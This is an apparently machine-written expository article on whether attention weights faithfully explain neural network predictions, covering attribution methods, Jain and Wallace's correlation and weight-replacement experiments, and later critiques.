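# Whether attention weights explain a neural network's predictions, and how dataset complexity affects their reliability

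## How attention weights are computed and why they are read as explanations

Attention lets a neural network combine the parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence, into a weighted average. The network computes new weights for each input. Each weight lies between zero and one, and the weights sum to one, so they resemble shares of credit. Researchers have often displayed them as a heatmap, which colours words with larger weights more strongly, to show which words led the network to its prediction.

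Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights can be read as explanations. A weight describes only one of the steps that a prediction depends on. The answer may also vary with the data. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) raised the possibility that an explanation method could be reliable for predicting the sentiment of movie reviews but not for some question-answering task.

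### A classifier with one attention step

Most of the debate concerns a small text classifier that uses attention once. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the general form of this classifier, which turns a text into a prediction as follows.

1. The network replaces each word with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned for that word.
2. An encoder turns the embeddings into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one vector for each position. The usual encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), which runs through the text once forwards and once backwards and carries information along from word to word.
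3. A scoring function gives each hidden state a single number, $s_i$.
4. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights: $a_i = \exp(s_i) / \sum_k \exp(s_k)$.
5. The network averages the hidden states with these weights. The result is the context vector, $c = \sum_i a_i h_i$.
6. An output layer multiplies $c$ by a learned vector $\theta$ and converts the result into a probability.

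Attention weights apply to hidden states, and a hidden state contains information about more than one word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, used a bidirectional encoder so that the vector at each position would summarise the words both before and after it. Each of their hidden states contains information about the whole sentence, especially the nearby words.

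Two scoring functions are common. The additive form is $s_i = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)$, where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters. The scaled dot-product form is $s_i = h_i \cdot q / \sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of the vectors. In both, $q$ is the query, a vector that the network compares with every hidden state. In question answering, $q$ represents the question. Classifiers that receive a single text have no question, so they usually either make $q$ a learned parameter that stays the same for every text or leave it out (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*). *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) uses a learned vector and likens it to a fixed query about which word is informative.

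The training data doesn't label which words deserve large weights. Training adjusts the scoring function together with all the other parameters only to reduce prediction error, so the weights take whatever values help the network classify. A useful baseline is uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight. Yang and colleagues compared learned attention with this baseline on six collections of reviews and questions, and found that it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

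A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the network classifies a three-word review as positive or negative, and that the scoring function gives the words 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these numbers are about 7, 2 and 1, so the softmax yields weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the output layer multiplies the context vector by $\theta$, and the context vector is a sum, the total score splits into one term per word:

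$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_i a_i \, (\theta \cdot h_i).$$

The output layer would give hidden state $i$ alone a score of $\theta \cdot h_i$. Suppose these scores are 1.2, 3 and −2, where positive scores favour classifying the review as positive.

| Word | Attention weight | Output layer's score for the hidden state | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Second | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
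| Third | 0.1 | −2 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.24 |

The total score is 1.24, which the logistic function converts into a probability of about 0.78 that the review is positive. A heatmap of this prediction would show only the weight column.

### Queries, keys and values in transformers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent encoder and introduced the transformer, a translation network that relates positions to one another through attention alone. Most large language models are now transformers. Their attention weights come from the same softmax, but each position has its own query.

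For every position, the network multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax over all $j$. The resulting weights $a_{ij}$ average the value vectors, so that $c_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the whole operation is

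$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these large scores push the softmax into a range where gradients almost vanish and training slows. The single-step classifier is a special case of this scheme that has one query and uses the hidden states as both keys and values.

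A transformer repeats the attention operation many times. Each layer contains several heads, which compute attention separately with their own learned matrices. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Residual connections add the input of both the attention and feed-forward parts to their outputs, so information can pass through a layer without going through its attention weights. *Attention Is All You Need* used six encoder layers with eight heads each, and *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) restates the same formulas for attention and its heads.

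For a sentence of 20 words, the single-step classifier produces 20 weights. Each head in a transformer encoder produces a 20-by-20 table, so the 48 encoder heads of the original model produce 19,200 weights in total. Anyone who wants one number per word has to choose how to combine them.

### From alignment grids to clinical explanations

People shown the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 will naturally take them as an explanation and conclude that the first word mattered most to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers often confuse two properties of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the prediction depended on, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together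 with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the forecast.

Researchers have read attention weights as measures of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues developed attention for machine translation, where earlier networks compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and translated much worse as sentences grew longer. With attention, the network computed a new context vector for each word of the translation. When both kinds of network trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. The paper also presented the weights as grids of English words against French words. In the grid for "European Economic Area", translated as "zone économique européenne", the network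 paired "zone" with "Area" and then moved back one English word at a time. Bahdanau and colleagues took such grids to show which source positions were more important for each French word.

In translation, a bilingual reader can check the grids by seeing whether the paired words are translations of each other. Most other tasks lack such a check, but the practice soon spread to them. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), on networks that write captions for images, listed the ability to visualise what the model "sees" as an advantage of attention. Yang and colleagues wrote that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to a classification. Their heatmaps highlighted words such as "delicious" and "terrible". Across restaurant and shop reviews, they also found that the weights on "good" rose with the reviewer's rating and the weights on "bad" fell. *A Structured Self-attentive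 Sentence Embedding* (2017) likewise offered heatmaps of reviews as an interpretation of its network, with "so much fun" among the highlighted phrases. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that transformers might prove more interpretable as a side benefit. All of this evidence concerns plausibility, meaning that large weights often fall on words a person would pick out. None of these demonstrations tested whether changing an input changed the prediction accordingly.

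Researchers also read attention weights as explanations in medicine, where the stakes are higher. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) used a model called RETAIN to predict heart failure from the health records of about 263,000 patients, who had made 14 million visits. RETAIN gives each past visit an attention weight, and the researchers identified the influential visits by the largest weights. They considered this weight insufficient for single diagnoses and medications, because it shows which visit was influential but not why. They therefore calculated each item's contribution by multiplying the visit weight by a second set of weights, the item's embedding, the output layer's parameters and the item's value. This product corresponds to the last column in the three-word example. The calculation is possible because RETAIN uses a simple linear embedding in place of recurrent hidden states,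 so each term in the sum belongs to one recorded item.

*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) applied attention to hospital discharge summaries, which staff must label with billing and diagnosis codes. Its network, CAML, selects from nearly 9,000 codes and computes separate attention weights for each, so each code has its own highlighted snippet. A physician then read snippets from four methods for 100 predicted codes, without knowing which method had produced each snippet.

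| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations, but a physician's approval of a snippet cannot show whether CAML's prediction depended on it. The word-overlap method in the second row finds the passage most similar to the code's description, without using a predictive model. It still did about as well as attention, although the comparison favoured it by leaving out the roughly 12 per cent of cases in which no words overlapped.

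By 2019 the view was common enough for Jain and Wallace to quote a summary of it from earlier work: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested its assumption that highly weighted inputs are responsible for the output. Their tests and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), began the present dispute. It mostly concerns what Bibal, Cardon and colleagues call local explanations in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), which account for one prediction, rather than global explanations of a model's behaviour as a whole.

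### Built-in explanations and their alternatives

An intrinsic explanation is read directly from quantities the model computes while predicting, such as attention weights. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Post-hoc methods usually produce feature importance, a score for how much each input contributed to a prediction, and the score depends on the method. Five methods recur in the debate.

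The gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding measures how quickly the prediction would change if the embedding changed slightly. Researchers reduce it to one number per word by taking its length or its dot product with the embedding. Gradients can miss an input that mattered. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

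Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as an all-zero embedding, to the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ for a network $F$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Several proofs show that this is the only method satisfying a particular set of axioms, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

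Leave-one-out deletes one word, runs the network again and records the change in the prediction. Jain and Wallace measured the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after the deletion. A variant sets the word's embedding to zero instead of deleting the word.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many copies of the input with random words removed and collects the network's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model with few terms to those predictions, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the words' scores.

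*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This value is the change in the model's output when the feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Twenty words have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so practical versions approximate the average. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes how Kernel SHAP does this with a linear model, as LIME does.

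These methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the numbers can be changed from zero to their input values. It assigns one half to each, because the output stays at zero until the second number is changed. The methods differ here because the function contains a feature interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it somewhat subjective to prefer one division over the other.

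The methods also differ in cost, which is one reason for the appeal of attention.

| Method | Computation for a text of $n$ words |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | None beyond the prediction itself |
| Gradient | One backward pass through the network |
| Integrated gradients | Typically 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ predictions, including the original |
| LIME | One prediction for each altered copy, often thousands |
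| Exact Shapley values | Grows exponentially with $n$ |

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier. Bastings and Filippova still considered efficiency a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and a single extra pass.

A stronger reason to read attention weights as explanations is that they come from the model itself. LIME fits a second model that may imitate the first one badly, whereas the network itself multiplies its hidden states by the attention weights. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) argues that although no one can interpret the six million parameters of a CAML variant one by one, its attention weights indicate which regions of a document counted for more in the final classification. This accurately describes the averaging step, but it may not accurately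 describe the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, and asked that intrinsic explanations face the same tests of faithfulness as post-hoc ones.

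## Comparing attention weights with other measures of feature importance

If attention weights show which words a prediction depended on, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of feature importance do. Jain and Wallace tested this in 2019 and found that the rankings agreed only weakly when the encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, but much better when it was a simpler network that processed each word separately. Later researchers repeated the comparison with more methods and found that post-hoc measures of importance often disagree with one another too, which makes the weak agreement harder to interpret.

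### The 2019 correlation experiment

Jain and Wallace trained single-step attention classifiers on twelve tasks. Seven were classification tasks with two possible labels:

- the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST)
- the sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDB)
- whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction
- whether a newsgroup post is about hockey or baseball
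- whether a news article is about business or world affairs
- whether a hospital discharge summary has the billing code for diabetes
- whether a discharge summary describes acute or chronic anaemia

Four tasks involved answering questions. One used CNN news articles, and the other three came from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories whose questions require one, two or three supporting statements. In the last task, SNLI, the network reads two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

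For each text in the test set, the experiment had four steps.

1. Run the network and record its attention weights and its prediction.
2. Calculate a gradient score for each word, which is the absolute value of the dot product between the word's embedding and the gradient.
3. Calculate a leave-one-out score for each word.
4. Measure how well the attention ranking matches the gradient ranking, and then how well it matches the leave-one-out ranking.

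Jain and Wallace used gradients to measure how a prediction would respond to a small change in a word if the attention weights stayed fixed. Leave-one-out instead deletes one word at a time, and the network computes new attention weights after each deletion.

### How Kendall's coefficient works

The fourth step used Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, $\tau$, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put its two items in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ items,

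$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and it averages 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose that a four-word text has these scores:

| Word | Attention weight | Change when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Four words make six pairs. Only the second and third words swap places between the two columns, so five pairs are concordant and one is discordant, and $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$. If $\tau = 0.4$, the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for unrelated rankings.

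### Results for each dataset

The table gives the average coefficients that Jain and Wallace reported. Where a cell has more than one number, each belongs to a different class.

| Task | Average length in words | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simpler encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
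| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.29, 0.44 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Business or world news | 36 | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.78, 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| bAbI, one statement | 8 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
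| bAbI, two statements | 67 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| bAbI, three statements | 421 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.16, 0.36, 0.34 | 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 |

With the LSTM, no average correlation reached 0.5. The correlation between attention weights and gradients was statistically significant for every IMDB review and every discharge summary, but for only about half of the SST sentences. This difference is mostly due to length, since a long document has enough words to make even a weak correlation significant.

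Agreement between attention weights and the other measures varied between datasets, with no simple link to difficulty. Telling hockey from baseball gave some of the lowest coefficients, although the classifier did very well on it, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.94. In bAbI, agreement with gradients fell to about zero when a question needed two statements and recovered when it needed three. In another version of Jain and Wallace's paper, the coefficient for two statements is 0.17, so that result may depend heavily on the particular trained network. Jain and Wallace noticed better agreement in the drug reaction tweets and the diabetes data, where a few words are strong signs of the positive class. With leave-one-out, the difference between classes is clear for the tweets, at 0.44 for the positive class and 0.29 for the negative, but small for diabetes.

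The choice of encoder made a larger difference than the choice of dataset. The simpler encoder passes each word's embedding through one linear layer and sets negative results to zero, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. With this encoder, attention weights agreed more closely with gradients on every task than they did with the LSTM, and their agreement with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher on average. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM lowered agreement because it mixes information from the whole text into each hidden state, while the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

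Part of the simpler encoder's advantage comes from how the experiment measured gradients. The experiment held the attention weights fixed, so a word's gradient score in this encoder is the product of its own attention weight, a term that depends on that word, and a factor common to all words. The score therefore already includes the weight it is compared with. The simpler encoder was also much less accurate at answering questions, so on those tasks the two columns compare networks of unequal quality.

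### Small weights can hide agreement about the important words

Kendall's coefficient counts every pair of words equally, including pairs that hardly matter. A softmax over a long text usually produces many weights close to zero, and their order may be little more than noise. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates the problem with two invented explanations of one sentence.

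| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| old | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| movie | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rashomon | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| great | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both methods give "great" by far the highest score, so its pairs with the other six words are all concordant. The methods rank those six words in opposite orders, so the other 15 pairs are discordant and $\tau = (6 - 15)/21 = -0.43$. Pearson's coefficient, which compares the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

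The problem is worse for longer texts. Suppose two methods agree on the ten most important words of a 179-word review, and on their order, but rank the other 169 at random. Of the 15,931 pairs, 1,735 are sure to be concordant and the rest cancel out on average, so the expected coefficient is only 0.11. The averages of 0.43 and 0.44 for IMDB are well above this, but they do not show whether attention and gradients agreed about the few words a reader would notice in a heatmap. One remedy is a weighted version of the coefficient that counts the top of the ranking more heavily. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare the strongest components of two language models.

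Jain and Wallace acknowledged this shortcoming and gave two reasons to doubt that noise was the whole explanation. First, noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet that correlation was on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than either measure's correlation with the LSTM's attention weights, except on SNLI. Second, noise should also have lowered the results for the simpler encoder, which processed the same texts. These are good reasons to believe that the LSTM's weights rank words differently from the other two measures, but they do not rule out strong agreement about the top few words. Jain and Wallace left that possibility open because they saw no obvious way to decide how many words to compare.

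### Post-hoc methods also disagree with one another

Low agreement with another measure counts against attention only if that measure is right. Jain and Wallace did not claim that gradients or leave-one-out give the true importance of features, and they admitted that how much correlation a reliable explanation needs is subjective. They still thought that consistently poor agreement with several measures should worry anyone who relies on attention. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this part of the experiment as valid but disputed the rest.

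In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared post-hoc methods with one another as well as with attention. They used LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores words by how far the network's internal activations differ from those for a reference input. They also used Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of SHAP that build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

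They applied these methods to an LSTM classifier like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. They used attention rollout to combine DistilBERT's attention weights from all layers into one score per word. Two datasets contained single texts (SST-2 and IMDb), and three contained pairs of texts (SNLI, the similar MNLI, and pairs of Quora questions that might be duplicates). They trained each network three times and, for each trained copy, explained its predictions on 500 randomly chosen test examples.

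The table shows the range of average Kendall coefficients. The last column leaves out the two pairs where one method builds on the other.

| Network and input | Attention and post-hoc methods | Post-hoc methods with one another |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single texts | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| LSTM, pairs of texts | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.50 |
| DistilBERT, single texts | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
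| DistilBERT, pairs of texts | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.23 |

On DistilBERT, attention agrees with the post-hoc methods about as well as they agree with one another. For IMDb reviews, the coefficient between attention and DeepLIFT is 0.25, compared with only 0.07 between LIME and DeepLIFT. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which estimate the same quantity, have coefficients between 0.04 and 0.18 on DistilBERT.

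Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations. They gave two reasons besides the low agreement among post-hoc methods. First, similar-looking explanations can have unrelated rankings. For one SST-2 sentence, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average rank correlation was 0.01. Second, the comparison assumes one ideal ranking, but there may be several reasonable ones. If two words together create a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which word should rank higher.

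Jukić and colleagues disagreed with this last argument. They argued that a trained network has only one true ranking of features for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. This follows only if both methods are meant to measure the same thing, and some methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, measure different things.

Jukić and colleagues also proposed using Pearson's coefficient instead of Kendall's, and Pearson's gave higher values in their experiments. On SST, the coefficient between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP rose from 0.70 to 0.87 for an LSTM, and the coefficient between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for DistilBERT. Some of this increase only reflects the coefficients' different scales. For two normally distributed quantities, for example, a Kendall coefficient of 0.10 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient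 of about 0.16. Neely and colleagues had also tried Pearson's coefficient and got similar results, so the choice of coefficient is probably not the main reason for the disagreement on transformers.

Neely and colleagues recommended trying several explanation methods and having people check whether the results match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. The human check measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

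### What low agreement can still show

A low rank correlation coefficient shows that two methods explain the same prediction differently, at least over the full ranking of features. A user who has seen only the attention heatmap therefore can't assume that gradients or LIME would give a similar ranking.

The evidence against attention is stronger when the other methods agree among themselves. They do for the LSTM on single texts, the kind of classifier at the centre of the 2019 debate. Four of the five post-hoc methods in Neely and colleagues' comparison use gradients or a similar backward calculation, so they might agree because they share a flaw. The fifth, LIME, instead removes words and records the resulting predictions. Its coefficients on these texts were still between 0.44 and 0.65 with the other four methods, compared with 0.13 and 0.20 with attention. All five methods could still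 share an error, but it is more likely that the attention weights really differ from the words' influence. The DistilBERT results don't support this conclusion, because attention is not an outlier there.

Low agreement between measures can also be partly due to how the network represents text. Jukić and colleagues added a penalty during training that kept each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. On SST, the average Kendall coefficient between post-hoc methods rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for the LSTM and from 0.15 to 0.33 for DistilBERT, generally with little loss of accuracy. The methods themselves had not changed, so the higher agreement must have come from the change in the networks.

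### Recent comparisons outside text classification

Attention rankings can even be the opposite of those from other measures. Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, trained a graph attention network to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls by gene activity in their blood. Each node in the network is a gene, and attention weights determine how much information each gene receives from the genes linked to it. Ali averaged the weights on each gene's links and compared the resulting ranking with SHAP and with permutation importance, which measures how much worse the network's predictions become when one gene's values are shuffled among the participants.

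The study used Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks and also runs from −1 to 1.

| Rankings compared | All 475 genes | Top 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and permutation importance | −0.35 | −0.57 |
| Attention and SHAP | −0.22 | −0.41 |
| Permutation importance and SHAP | 0.27 | Not given |

Genes with large attention weights thus tended to matter less by the other two measures. Ali suggested that the attention weights had tracked some dominant technical or structural feature of the data, such as the total RNA in a sample or the number of links a gene has. Several of the genes with the most attention correlated with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell, which would be expected if they reflected total RNA. The number of links is also a plausible cause, because a softmax divides a total weight of one among a gene's neighbours. A gene with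 many neighbours therefore tends to have small weights on its incoming links, even if it affects much of the network.

The study is weak evidence about attention in general. It had 76 participants, 39 of them with ADHD, and the network did not clearly learn to recognise the condition, since its accuracy was not significantly different from that of networks trained on shuffled diagnoses ($p = 0.327$). When a network has learned little, any measure of what its predictions depend on will be unstable, and permutation importance and SHAP agreed only weakly with each other. The correlation of −0.57 may also be partly due to how the genes were selected. If the top 100 came from both rankings combined, the selection would push the correlation down, because a gene could enter by ranking high on just one measure.

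In the same month, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) reported a much more favourable result for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head passes on from the word receiving the attention, then added up the results for each word across all heads. They compared these totals with a gradient-based measure of how strongly each word affected the model's predictions throughout the document. Across 85 documents, the average Spearman coefficient was 0.635, or 0.534 with the weights alone.

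These totals describe a word's influence over a whole document, so they do not show that attention explains any single prediction. Maiorca and colleagues also measured word influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model without an attention mechanism. Influence in these models matched transformers' attention totals about as well as influence measured in transformers did. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the text, because certain words affect the predictions of most language models and also receive a lot of attention in most transformers. The correlation can be high for this reason even if the attention weights do not give those words their influence.

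## Replacing the attention weights and checking the prediction

Changing the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone is a more direct test of whether they influence a prediction than correlating them with other measures, which can't establish that influence. Jain and Wallace did this in their second experiment and found that very different weights often gave almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained network had computed those weights. They found alternatives by training networks, but these were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

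### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once on each text, kept its hidden states and replaced the attention weights. They first shuffled the original weights among the words 100 times. After each shuffle, they recorded the total variation distance (TVD) between the new prediction and the original, which they also used for leave-one-out. With two classes, TVD equals the change in the probability of either class. They took the median of the 100 distances.

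For many texts, the median change in the prediction after shuffling the attention weights was small, even though one word had a large weight. In the main example, a film reviewer considers walking out after 15 minutes and later writes "what a waste of time". The network gave this review a 0.01 probability of being positive and, judging by the heatmap, "waste" was largely responsible. Shuffling the weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006.

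This can happen when the hidden states resemble one another. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a total score of about −4.6. If the output layer gave every hidden state in the review a score of −4.6, every set of weights would produce the same average. An LSTM can come close to this, because its hidden states for most of the words may encode a negative judgement.

Shuffling the attention weights did change many predictions in the diabetes data, at least for the positive class. Jain and Wallace again attributed this to the few words that strongly indicate diabetes, since the predicted probability drops when those words lose their weight.

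### Searching for the most different weights

Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. If $a$ is the original set of weights, $\tilde a$ a new set and $\hat y(a)$ the prediction that $a$ produces, the search for one new set is

$$\max_{\tilde a} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde a), \hat y(a)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

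The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $m_i = (a_i + \tilde a_i)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(\tilde a, a) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \tilde a_i \ln\frac{\tilde a_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{m_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when no word has weight in both. The full search looked for several new sets at once and favoured sets that also differed from one another. For each text, Jain and Wallace reported the largest divergence that stayed within the tolerance.

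For the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be primarily responsible for the prediction. They printed eight more examples from different datasets, in which the new weights changed the output by 0.001 to 0.006.

Many texts in the test sets had adversarial weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original weight on one word was large. The diabetes data were again an exception, since the divergence was low for positive cases and high for negative ones.

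### Why such weights are easy to find

The three-word review from the first section shows how different weights can produce the same output.

| Word | Output layer's score for the hidden state | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 0.2 | 0.648 |
| Third | −2 | 0.1 | 0.352 |
| Total score | | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The first word's weight drops from the largest to zero, but the predicted probability is still 0.78. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.34, about half the maximum. Many other sets give the same prediction. For any first weight $a_1$ between 0 and about 0.978, the total stays at 1.24 if the second weight is $0.648 - 0.64a_1$ and the third is $0.352 - 0.36a_1$.

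If $n$ weights must sum to one, $n - 1$ of them can vary freely, and keeping one output score constant reduces that number to $n - 2$, or 177 for an average IMDB review of 179 words. *Attention is not not Explanation* also compares 179 weights with a single output to argue that Jain and Wallace's success was unsurprising. It notes that the shuffling test showed less of this freedom for the CNN questions, which have many possible answers and therefore impose more constraints.

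The tolerance makes the search even easier when the network is confident. If the original probability is 0.01, any new probability up to 0.02 counts as unchanged, so any total score below about −3.9 is acceptable.

The number of free quantities doesn't determine how far the weights can move, because no weight can be negative. Suppose the output layer gives one hidden state a score of 5 and all the others −1. A total score of 3 then requires a weight of two thirds on the first, and only the remaining third can be divided differently among the others. This may be why the search had trouble finding different weights for the positive diabetes cases. A film review usually contains several passages that would each justify the same label, so its weights can move further.

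The argument extends to transformers, where a head outputs a vector instead of a single score. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that infinitely many sets of weights generally produce the same head output when the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) exceeds the length of the head's value vectors by more than one. In BERT, a widely used transformer encoder, these vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 quantities free to vary in each row of the attention table. The proof guarantees only that some change is possible, and the change may be tiny if almost all the weight is on one token.

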